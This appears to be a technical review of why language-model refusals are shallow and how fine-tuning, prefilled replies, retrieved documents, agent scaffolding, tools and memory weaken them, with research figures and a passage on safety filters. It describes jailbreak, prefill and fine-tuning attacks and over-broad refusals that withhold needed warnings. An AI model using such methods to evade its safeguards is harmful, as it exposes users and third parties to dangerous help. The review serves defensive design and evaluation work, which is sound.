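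Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal, so blocking a single direction is only one of several ways to lose a refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal instead of calculating them from averages, and found several that worked independently. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions controls refusal.

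In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals given for different reasons, such as harmful content, missing information or a task the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, these refusals had clearly different directions, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. When the direction for harmful content was removed, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. A chatbot may therefore still decline questions it cannot answer after it has stopped refusing harmful ones.

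The most practically promising finding concerns the difference between detecting harm and refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the special tokens that software adds after it. Activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse it at the second.

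To test whether the harm and refusal signals were separate, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal signal did not. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harm signal in place, so the model answers a request that it still represents internally as harmful.

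In tests of three models, refusals depended on formatting. Leaving out the special tokens after the user's instruction, without changing the words of the request, cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 per cent and the other two models' refusals by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harm and refusal in certain layers, with the same structure in five model families. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted harmful answers by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further the answer had gone. A provider could use such signals to stop a harmful answer partway through. The garden shop's developer could not, because providers of closed models do not normally give customers access to activations.

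### When the developer trains the model further

Developers can train an open model on their own examples, and some providers allow this for hosted models too. The garden shop might use old customer conversations to teach the model the shop's style. Qi and others reported in 2023 that even harmless training data could weaken refusals, and a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues offers an explanation and some figures.

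They trained two small models on three ordinary tasks, then gave each the same 330 harmful requests as before, with GPT-4 judging the answers:

| Share of harmful answers | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| After training on summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| After training on database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| After training on school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

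Nothing in this data encourages harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow refusals are easy to overwrite because further training changes a model's predictions most at the start of its answers, where the refusals are. They saw this most clearly in a deliberate attack, in which six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Harmless data can overwrite refusals too, presumably because every example shows the assistant starting the task immediately.

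If that is right, protecting the opening tokens should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues changed the training to penalise large shifts in the first five tokens much more than in later ones. Llama-2 then gave harmful answers to 3.2 per cent of requests after training on either summaries or database queries, and to 2.0 per cent after training on mathematics. It learned the first two tasks almost as well as before, but its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7 per cent. A developer using a hosted model would need the provider to add this penalty.

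Gemma's results show that harmless training does not always do much damage, and two models are too few to show how common Llama-2's losses are. Results for larger, closed models appear more reassuring. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on uncorrupted medical examples, and the models recommended dangerous drug combinations in 1 per cent of cases or fewer, about as often as before. After training on poisoned examples, GPT-4 recommended them in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 60 per cent.

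However, the clean test used ordinary patient notes and included no request that the models should have refused. Good medical examples did not make the advice dangerous, but the test did not measure whether the models would still refuse to explain how to poison someone. A developer would have to test that separately after each round of training.

### Differences between models

If refusals depend so much on training, they should vary widely between models from different providers. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public collections, some of which included attacks of 56 kinds, and made 4.6 million calls. An automated judge classified each answer nine times, and they used the majority classification.

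OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. Seed-OSS, Mistral's 2023 model and the models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model were the least safe. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem, as Wei and colleagues had predicted. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama models and DeepSeek's larger R1 imitations tended to be more vulnerable.

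Training after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of Qwen3-Next built on the same base model, one for quick answers and one for long reasoning, differed considerably in safety. Later training can also weaken refusals. DeepSeek took Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, and trained it to imitate R1 using examples of R1's reasoning. When misleading text followed a harmful request, the original model gave unsafe responses 7.9 per cent of the time on one collection, and the retrained model did so 58.6 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues found a similar loss of safety after ordinary tuning in a model a tenth the size.

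Li and colleagues also tested the same misleading text in two positions. It raised the average share of unsafe responses by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 34.6 to 41.4 points when placed at the beginning of the model's own reply. Li and colleagues explain that safety tuning teaches models to be suspicious of what users write, but rarely of text that appears to be the model's own. Their accompanying proof assumes that the model attends almost entirely to the latest tokens, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The measurements are strong evidence even without the proof, and they fit the idea of shallow refusals well.

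A planted review cannot normally insert text directly into the model's reply. But some providers let developers write the start of the reply, for example to set its format. Developers who use this feature should never include text from users or documents in that opening.

The attacks that worked best on recent open models included role play and instructions that set helpfulness against safety, both known since 2023. One role-play prompt, public since spring 2023, succeeded every time against four models released in 2025. Other weaknesses were specific to individual models, so a good average score does not reliably predict how a particular service will fail.

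Open models can tell a developer only so much about closed ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can test it without the provider's filters, control exactly where text goes in the prompt, and search automatically for strings that defeat it. Customers of a closed model see the combined effect of the model, its interface and any hidden checks. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on commercial services, using two of the five collections and placing misleading text at the start of the reply where the interface allowed it. These are the results for the larger collection:

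| Service | Unsafe responses to plain requests | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

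All of these services looked equally safe when given plain requests through a chat interface, so those results would have given a developer almost no help in choosing between them. The two DeepSeek rows show that the same model can be much less safe through a different interface. Grok's low figure is partly due to a separate safety check that returned an error, so it is weak evidence of how often Grok itself refuses. The low scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude are encouraging, but they come from a single kind of attack that did not adapt to the model, and Li and colleagues did not try the 56 techniques on these services.

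### Deciding before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can identify a harmful request before they begin the reply. Si and colleagues' policy-checking model works this way. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the refusals of current models as shallow. Its remedy is to train a model to write an assessment and an explicit decision before it responds. This training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, rather than only in the opening words of a refusal.

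Li and colleagues' results support the general idea. When they started GPT-OSS-120B's reply with strongly misleading text, 35.2 per cent of its responses on one collection were unsafe with quick answers, and none were with long reasoning switched on. In their examples, the reasoning included doubts about the planted text, and the model went back to refusing.

For plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks, the benefit was inconsistent, and the scoring makes it hard to judge. A response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe, and the judge sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it. These are the results for four models on a collection that included many jailbreaks:

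| Model | Quick answer unsafe | Final answer unsafe after reasoning | Reasoning or answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues report that reasoning tripled Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses. The rate roughly doubled when they counted only final answers, which are all a customer sees if the service hides the reasoning. On average across the four models, reasoning made little difference to how often final answers were unsafe. A developer who displays or stores the reasoning would face a greater risk.

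Later training seems to have reduced unsafe responses. In a test with misleading text after the request, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba had retrained specifically for reasoning gave unsafe responses 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for the original in its reasoning mode. But Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the second-safest of the 32 models, gave unsafe responses about four times as often when attackers used the kind of text encoding that had worked on GPT-4 in 2023.

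## How the service's own additions weaken refusals

A developer can weaken a model's refusals by training it on the company's own data, but also without changing the model. The documents, tools and instructions that turn a general model into a gardening assistant also change the prompt in which the model reads every request. Several groups have measured how these additions affect refusals when a user asks for something harmful without injecting any instructions.

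### Retrieved documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieval makes a service safer, as it might if a chatbot that answers from a vetted catalogue relies less on what it learned from the internet. They used 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each question without documents, then again with the five English Wikipedia passages that a standard keyword search ranked highest, out of about 20 million. They kept the instructions as similar as possible, telling the model to use only its own knowledge in one case and only the passages in the other. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

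Retrieval greatly increased unsafe answers in eight of the eleven models. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and those answers spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all 16. Letting the model use its own knowledge alongside the retrieved passages made almost no further difference.

The obvious suspect is Wikipedia itself, which contains some dangerous information. An and colleagues therefore had two models check the passages, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models objected to the same passage. Only 5.3 per cent of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question, mostly for questions about malware. These are the rates of unsafe answers for eight of the models:

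| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe passages were much more dangerous one by one, but they were so rare that they caused few of the failures. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as

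$$0.947 \times 7.9\% \;+\; 0.053 \times 31.5\% \;\approx\; 7.5\% + 1.7\% \;=\; 9.2\%$$

so more than four in five of its unsafe answers came with passages that counted as safe.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. It turned a passage on how police track fleeing cars into advice on escaping them, and a passage on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In others, the model added dangerous material from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the passages. It had not given that material when asked without documents.

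An and colleagues suspect that both patterns arise because safety tuning taught the model to refuse questions, while the retrieval prompt sets it a different task, summarising sources. They also suspect that relevant, respectable text may make the subject look harmless, and that once the model has started to answer, it draws on everything it knows. They did not look inside the models, but their explanation fits well with the evidence that safety tuning works mainly on the opening of an answer. If a prompt full of source material makes the model more likely to open with a phrase like "According to the documents", it also makes a refusal less likely.

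An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, which looks like an exception, was bad at using documents. They gave the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Gemma answered 42.5 per cent correctly and declined 22.2 per cent, while no other model declined more than 4.7 per cent. A more capable version might have been less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its rate of unsafe answers low and had the highest score on the harmless questions, 77.8 per cent, so a model can evidently use documents well and still refuse harmful requests.

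Retrieval made one kind of attack harder. An and colleagues ran two automated searches for text that, when added to a harmful question, stops the model from refusing. They used 50 questions for each of two models and ran each search five times per question. Text that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed with retrieval, however many passages they included. Searching with the passages already in the prompt found text that worked more often, but adding that text to the question changed which passages the retriever fetched, and the success rate fell again.

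This kind of text depends on the exact prompt, so retrieval disrupts it as a side effect. Readable text from one search carried over slightly better than gibberish from another, which suggests that attacks in ordinary language may survive a change of prompt more easily. A service could therefore resist strings copied from research on the bare model and still answer more plainly worded harmful questions than the bare model does.

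### When the documents contain the answer

Some of the difference between the two columns in the table of Wikipedia results may come from the questions rather than the passages. The questions with unsafe passages are different from those with safe ones, and they are disproportionately about malware, a subject on which Llama-3-8B's refusals were already weak without documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that contained harmful answers, and the researchers used a balanced set of 346. They put each question to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic but without the answer, and with articles on unrelated subjects such as birds and botanical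 gardens. They supplied the documents directly, so a model could not appear safe just because a search program had failed to find the dangerous article.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared each response with the expected harmful answer. These are the shares of responses that supplied it:

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
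| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated judges, which often disagreed, also rated whether the responses were harmful. By majority vote, they flagged fewer responses than one would expect from the table, partly because some correct answers only described historical events. The pattern was still similar: every model gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were unrelated. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed at roughly their original rates or below, Phi's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen's rose clearly.

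Qwen responded to one request by stating that the documents did not contain what the user wanted, then giving a dangerous procedure from its training. When the documents were unrelated to the request, it gave the same statement without the procedure. This is the second pattern An and colleagues describe, and it seems to require documents on the subject of the request.

The low rates with unrelated documents are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because many of the responses declined only on the grounds that the documents lacked the information. Only some objected to the request itself. When Phi-4 was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents and had no documents, it responded that the subject was inappropriate. When it had articles about gardening, it replied only that they did not cover the matter. A chatbot that declines for this reason may answer once someone adds an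 article containing the information to its collection.

Both studies found that dangerous documents weaken refusals, but they disagree about whether harmless ones do. The most likely reason is that they used different kinds of questions. An and colleagues' collection included political campaigning, financial advice and writing requests. A model asked to write a misleading speech can use material from almost any article on the subject. *RAG-Safety-Bench* excluded requests for harmful content or specialised advice. Its questions ask for a particular piece of information, so an article that lacks it is not much help.

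The two studies also define "safe" differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a model found that the on-topic articles did not even partly answer it. An and colleagues called a passage unsafe only when two models agreed, and then corrected the false alarms. This procedure can easily miss partial answers, so some of their safe passages may have been more useful to a wrongdoer than the label implies. Their keyword search also selected passages that shared words with the question, while the on-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench* could be only loosely related to the subject.

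Finally, the models differed. Without any documents, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers only 0.3 per cent of the time, so its rate could hardly fall, while Gemma-3 and Ministral-3 gave them about a quarter of the time. An instruction to use only the documents could lower the rate for those two models by keeping them from using what they had learned in training. Running both sets of questions on the same models would show how much each of these differences matters.

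The condition with the answer present is the realistic one for the garden shop. A manufacturer's leaflet has to state how dangerous a slug killer is to dogs, and a customer with a dog needs the chatbot to read it. The search program will fetch the same leaflet for a visitor who wants to poison a neighbour's dog. Nobody has tampered with the leaflet, and the shop can't sensibly remove it.

### What helps with retrieval

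Curation, or removing dangerous documents from the collection, would help much more in one study than in the other. If An and colleagues had replaced every unsafe passage with a safe one, and Llama-3-8B had then handled the affected questions like the rest, its rate would have fallen only from 9.2 to 7.9 per cent. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, by contrast, Qwen supplied the harmful answer 82.9 per cent of the time when the article was present and 17.3 per cent when related articles replaced it. Curation therefore helps most when a service's collection holds specific dangerous facts that its users do not need.

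Instructions can also help somewhat. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave four small open models and GPT-4o-mini access to Wikipedia or to web search, and compared their refusals with those of the same models working alone. They then added safety wording that told the model to consider ethical and legal problems before it searched and to check its answer before it replied. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rates on their two sets of harmful requests come to:

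| Set-up | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 97% | 84% |
| With Wikipedia | 80% | 63% |
| With Wikipedia and safety wording | 85% | 72% |
| With web search | 78% | 61% |
| With web search and safety wording | 86% | 70% |

The web rows come from one of the two search agents built for the study. In these averages, the wording recovered between a third and just under half of the lost refusals, but it did not help every model. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused 85 per cent of the first set without the wording and 76 per cent with it, a difference that may be due to chance.

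Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens refusals. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a single document accounted for most of the effect. Retrieving ten documents per search over several rounds added little, and using a more accurate search program did not weaken refusals further. An and colleagues also found that one passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, although more passages tended to make it worse still.

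But the results with unrelated articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench* make it hard to attribute weaker refusals to added text regardless of its content. Yu and colleagues' agents also differed from the bare models in their prompts, which told them to search, fetch and summarise. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may crowd out safety considerations, or that the model comes to treat its job as gathering information. Their experiment cannot separate those effects from the effect of the documents.

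An and colleagues recommend a more basic remedy, safety tuning on examples that include retrieved documents. This would address the mismatch they suspect between training and use, but they did not test it, and the provider would have to do it. A developer can instead choose the model carefully. Apart from Gemma-7B, the models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them. Developers can't rely on this pattern, though, because Qwen was the third safest of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* without documents but the least safe with either the answer or related articles in the prompt.

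### Where the user's request goes

Many services now use the model as an agent. The model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or calling a program, and the surrounding software carries them out and reports the results back to it. The developer has to tell the model which actions are available and remind it at each step what the user wanted, which adds a good deal of text to the prompt.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tested which parts of a web-browsing agent affected refusals. They started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of OpenHands, an agent platform, step by step. At each stage they gave it ten harmful requests, three times each, and people read most of the results. They counted a response as a clear denial if the model declined and stopped at once.

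| Set-up | Clear denials | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, request in the user's message | 100% | 30 |
| Request also in the system prompt | 93.3% | 28 |
| The same, with a list of actions and the whole plan written at once | 83.3% | 25 |
| The same, but choosing one action at a time | 73.3% | 22 |
| Full agent, which also sees web pages and its own past actions | 53.3% | 16 |
| Full agent without rewording of the request | 66.7% | 20 |
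| Full agent on real websites instead of imitations | 10.0% | 3 |

If the 30 runs were independent, 16 denials would be compatible with a true denial rate of about 36 to 70 per cent. They were not really independent, because the same ten requests were each run three times. If the model tended to treat a request the same way every time, the range would be closer to 26 to 79 per cent. The fall from 100 to 53.3 per cent is still too large to dismiss, but it was measured on one model and ten tasks.

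The evidence for the individual steps is much weaker. Adding the request to the system prompt reduced the denials by two, which could both have come from a single request. Another comparison in the same experiment gives better evidence that placement matters. When the request was only in the user's message, adding the list of actions changed nothing, and GPT-4o declined all 30 times whether it planned ahead or worked step by step. With the request in the system prompt as well, GPT-4o declined only 22 times when it worked step by step.

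Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety tuning seldom includes harmful requests in the system prompt, so the model has not learned to refuse them there. The model's tendency to favor privileged text would also make it more likely to comply. A developer who puts a user's request in the system prompt therefore accidentally gives it the priority that an injection tries to gain.

OpenHands also has a model reword the user's request before passing it on. The rewording sometimes softened a harmful request or added details the user never gave. Passing on the original wording instead raised clear denials by 13.3 percentage points, or four runs.

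On real websites, the agent denied only three requests outright, but it completed a harmful task only once in 30 runs, compared with ten times on the imitation sites. In seven other runs it refused at some point but kept acting. The real pages were too complicated for it. As with Gemma-7B, the agent's lack of skill limited the harm, and that protection weakens as agents improve.

Based on the experiment, the simplest design change is to keep the user's words unaltered in the user message and reserve the system prompt for the developer's own text. If the model loses track of the goal over a long task, the developer could add a reminder in a later user message. In Chiang and colleagues' partial set-up, there were 30 denials with the request in the user message and 22 with it in the system prompt, but they did not test a full agent with the request kept out of the system prompt.

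### Visible tools

More recent experiments suggest that access to tools matters in its own right. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, left the wording of each task unchanged and varied what surrounded it. The averages over the eight models are:

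| Surroundings of the request | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 92% | 72.5% to 99.8% |
| System prompt encourages tool use, but no tools | 94% | 80.6% to 99.0% |
| Tools visible, model told to reply in words | 77% | 55.1% to 88.9% |
| The same, with a system prompt that also asks for a tool call | 69% | 39.5% to 85.0% |
| Tools visible, model told to call one | 53% | 9.6% to 79.4% |

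Calling the model an agent had very little effect on refusals. Showing it a tool that could do the harmful task reduced them, even though the prompt instructed it to answer in words, and instructing it to act reduced them further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1 per cent of the tasks in conversation but 9.6 per cent when instructed to call a tool.

Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score the conditions without tools, but scored the conditions with tools by checking for particular tool calls. This change in scoring method coincides with the first fall in refusals and may account for part of it. It cannot account for the further drop from 77 to 53 per cent, because they scored those conditions in the same way.

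They also found that harmful tasks were easy to tell from harmless ones in the models' activations, with or without tools. With tools, however, the harm signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between the harm signal and refusal with some jailbreaks, but here the cause was tools, an ordinary feature of the service.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refrains from the matching action. They wrote requests for finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls, such as retrieving protected data without authorisation. In five open models, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests that the model had refused in chat led to a forbidden call when it had tools.

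Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe, so the model was not especially careful. The requests in the setting with tools also named the tool to use, so the comparison between the two settings mixes the effect of having a tool with the effect of being told to use it. Many of the forbidden calls were actions, such as changing a grade. For this report, a forbidden call counts as harmful compliance only when the tool returns information the user should not have.

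Neither group tested the largest commercial models. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that agents built on GPT-4o, the model Chiang and colleagues used, never refused harmful tasks in the standard set-up, and that agents built on the newer GPT-5 did no better. When the researchers added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose, both models refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful tasks.

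The zero may partly reflect the agent's design, since a model that must pick from a list has no natural way to decline if the list contains only tools. Many real agents work from such a list, so the finding is still useful to developers. The harm score for GPT-4o, which measures how far the agent got with harmful tasks, fell from 0.31 to 0.07. GPT-4o still completed 93 per cent of harmless tasks and GPT-5 completed 99 per cent, so the change does not seem to have made the models too cautious. Of the design changes tested on agents, this one has the best evidence.

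### Memory and other ways of organising the work

Some agents keep notes on completed tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which such notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, although the notes were harmless. Like other retrieved documents, the notes are added to what the model reads, but they consist almost entirely of instructions for acting. For instance, a routine for lighting something is harmless until the agent reuses it in a household where it could start a fire.

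The garden shop could create the same problem by storing its chatbot's best past answers as examples for new ones. Every example would show the assistant helping, much as every example does in fine-tuning on harmless data. The shop could store some refusals too as a precaution, but the published excerpts of evidence on memory do not include a test of this.

Extra layers do not always make a model less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct prompting with three common ways of organising a model's work. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, direct prompting scored 83.5 per cent, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting scored 84.4 per cent, and a group of cooperating agents scored 87.6 per cent. Map-reduce, which divides the input into pieces, processes them separately and merges the results, scored 64.2 per cent.

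These scores measure truthfulness rather than refusal, so they cannot offset the losses in the agent experiments. They show that the arrangement of the parts matters more than their number. Splitting the input seems particularly risky for safety too, since a piece of a harmful request may look innocent by itself, but the truthfulness scores do not test that. A developer who uses map-reduce could have the model assess the whole request before dividing it.

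### The wording and length of the system prompt

The system prompt is the part of the service that a developer can change most easily. Gupta and colleagues tried three versions: a neutral description of the assistant's role, one with explicit safety reminders, and one that encouraged efficient use of tools. These are the shares of requests refused in chat that still led to a forbidden tool call:

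| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety reminders lowered the figure for every model, almost to zero for Gemma but only slightly for Mistral. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the figure for Mistral and Command R and slightly reduced it for the other three. Each entry is based on at most 128 requests, so small differences mean little. The columns may also cover somewhat different requests, since the reminders could have changed which ones the model refused in chat.

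Wording can have a far larger effect on models that otherwise rarely refuse. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), an audit on domestic abuse, compared prompts with and without language from the European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women. Without that language, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Mistral Small each refused fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6. With it, the six models together refused 1,918 of 1,920.

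The four permissive models evidently could refuse these prompts, and stating the relevant norm was enough to make them do so. This is encouraging for developers, who can write such a statement into their own instructions. However, the figures do not show whether the statement also makes the models refuse harmless questions. A chatbot that refused 99.9 per cent of anything mentioning abuse would be useless to a victim looking for help, so a developer would have to test the same wording on harmless questions about the subject.

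Safety wording seems to work best when it names what the model should avoid. Yu and colleagues' general advice to consider ethical concerns recovered less than half of the lost refusals on average, while the directive's specific wording produced almost complete refusal. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the models, requests and measures all differed.

There is less evidence that prompt length weakens refusals. Chiang and colleagues proposed that a long prompt full of web pages and past actions makes a harmful request harder to notice, but in their experiment length increased along with everything else. *RAG-Safety-Bench* is a better test, because its unrelated articles could total about 36,000 characters and still produced the fewest harmful answers. Length alone does not appear to be the cause, at least on that scale and in a single exchange. The topic of the extra text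 and the instructions for using it seem to matter more.

So there is little reason to expect that shortening a system prompt alone will help much. The garden shop would probably gain more from adding a sentence that tells the chatbot to give safety information about products but decline any request for help in harming a person or an animal. The shop should then test the chatbot with both the poisoning question and the customer's question about slug killer, keeping the leaflet in the prompt each time, because a rule that blocks both answers would leave a dog owner without the warning she came for.

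## How filters and the model's refusals combine

A safety rule in the garden shop's system prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas filters work separately from the model. How much protection the filters add depends largely on whether they miss the same harmful requests that the model answers.

### How filters decide

The simplest filters are word rules, which block any text that contains a listed word or pattern. They are fast and easy to explain, but crude. A rule against "poison" would block the dog owner's question about slug killer but miss a harmful question that avoids the word.

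Some filters are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to label messages and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's PromptGuard is trained to detect injections and jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. A developer may need both kinds, since injections and harmful requests can occur separately.

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. This requires no training, even when the developer edits the policy. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests Jev, a model that works similarly, as a filter. The developer writes a question, such as whether a message is harmful, and Jev returns a probability. The service blocks the message if the probability is above a threshold the developer chooses.

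Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared dedicated filters with general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public collections, roughly half of them harmful. These are some of the results:

| Filter | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Dedicated | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Dedicated | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | Dedicated | 13.1% | 10.9% |
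| GPT-4.1-mini | General | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B missed little because it flagged nearly everything, so it would have ranked among the best on a test made up only of harmful requests. The dedicated filters' misses are partly due to one of the collections, which tests whether a model can tell if everyday actions are immoral. Most safety filters are not designed for that.

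A filter's error rates can change greatly with the subject. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 each blocked over 98 per cent of harmful medical questions, but ShieldGemma wrongly blocked only 1.3 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 6.4 per cent for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma was the better choice for medical questions, although it had missed half the harmful items in Hu's broader mixture.

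### What each filter receives

Even an excellent classifier cannot judge text that the service never passes to it.

| What the filter receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The user's latest message | Earlier turns, retrieved text and tool results |
| The conversation so far | Retrieved text and tool results |
| The whole assembled prompt | Which instructions the developer authorised |
| The answer alone | Harm that is clear only from the question |
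| The answer with the conversation | Where a planted instruction came from |

Earlier turns matter because people rarely repeat themselves. A visitor's last message might be "And for a larger one?", which means nothing without the previous question. Filters can do well when they receive enough of the conversation. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. Llama Guard flagged 95 to 96 per cent of these attempts on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before the model answered. Xin and colleagues attribute such results to the harm still being visible in the final conversation. A filter that receives only the latest message would not have that context.

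A filter that is itself a language model can be thrown off by the same retrieved text as the model it protects, so giving it the documents may not stop injections. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* with three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages contained no attack, so a reliable filter should have given the same verdict both times.

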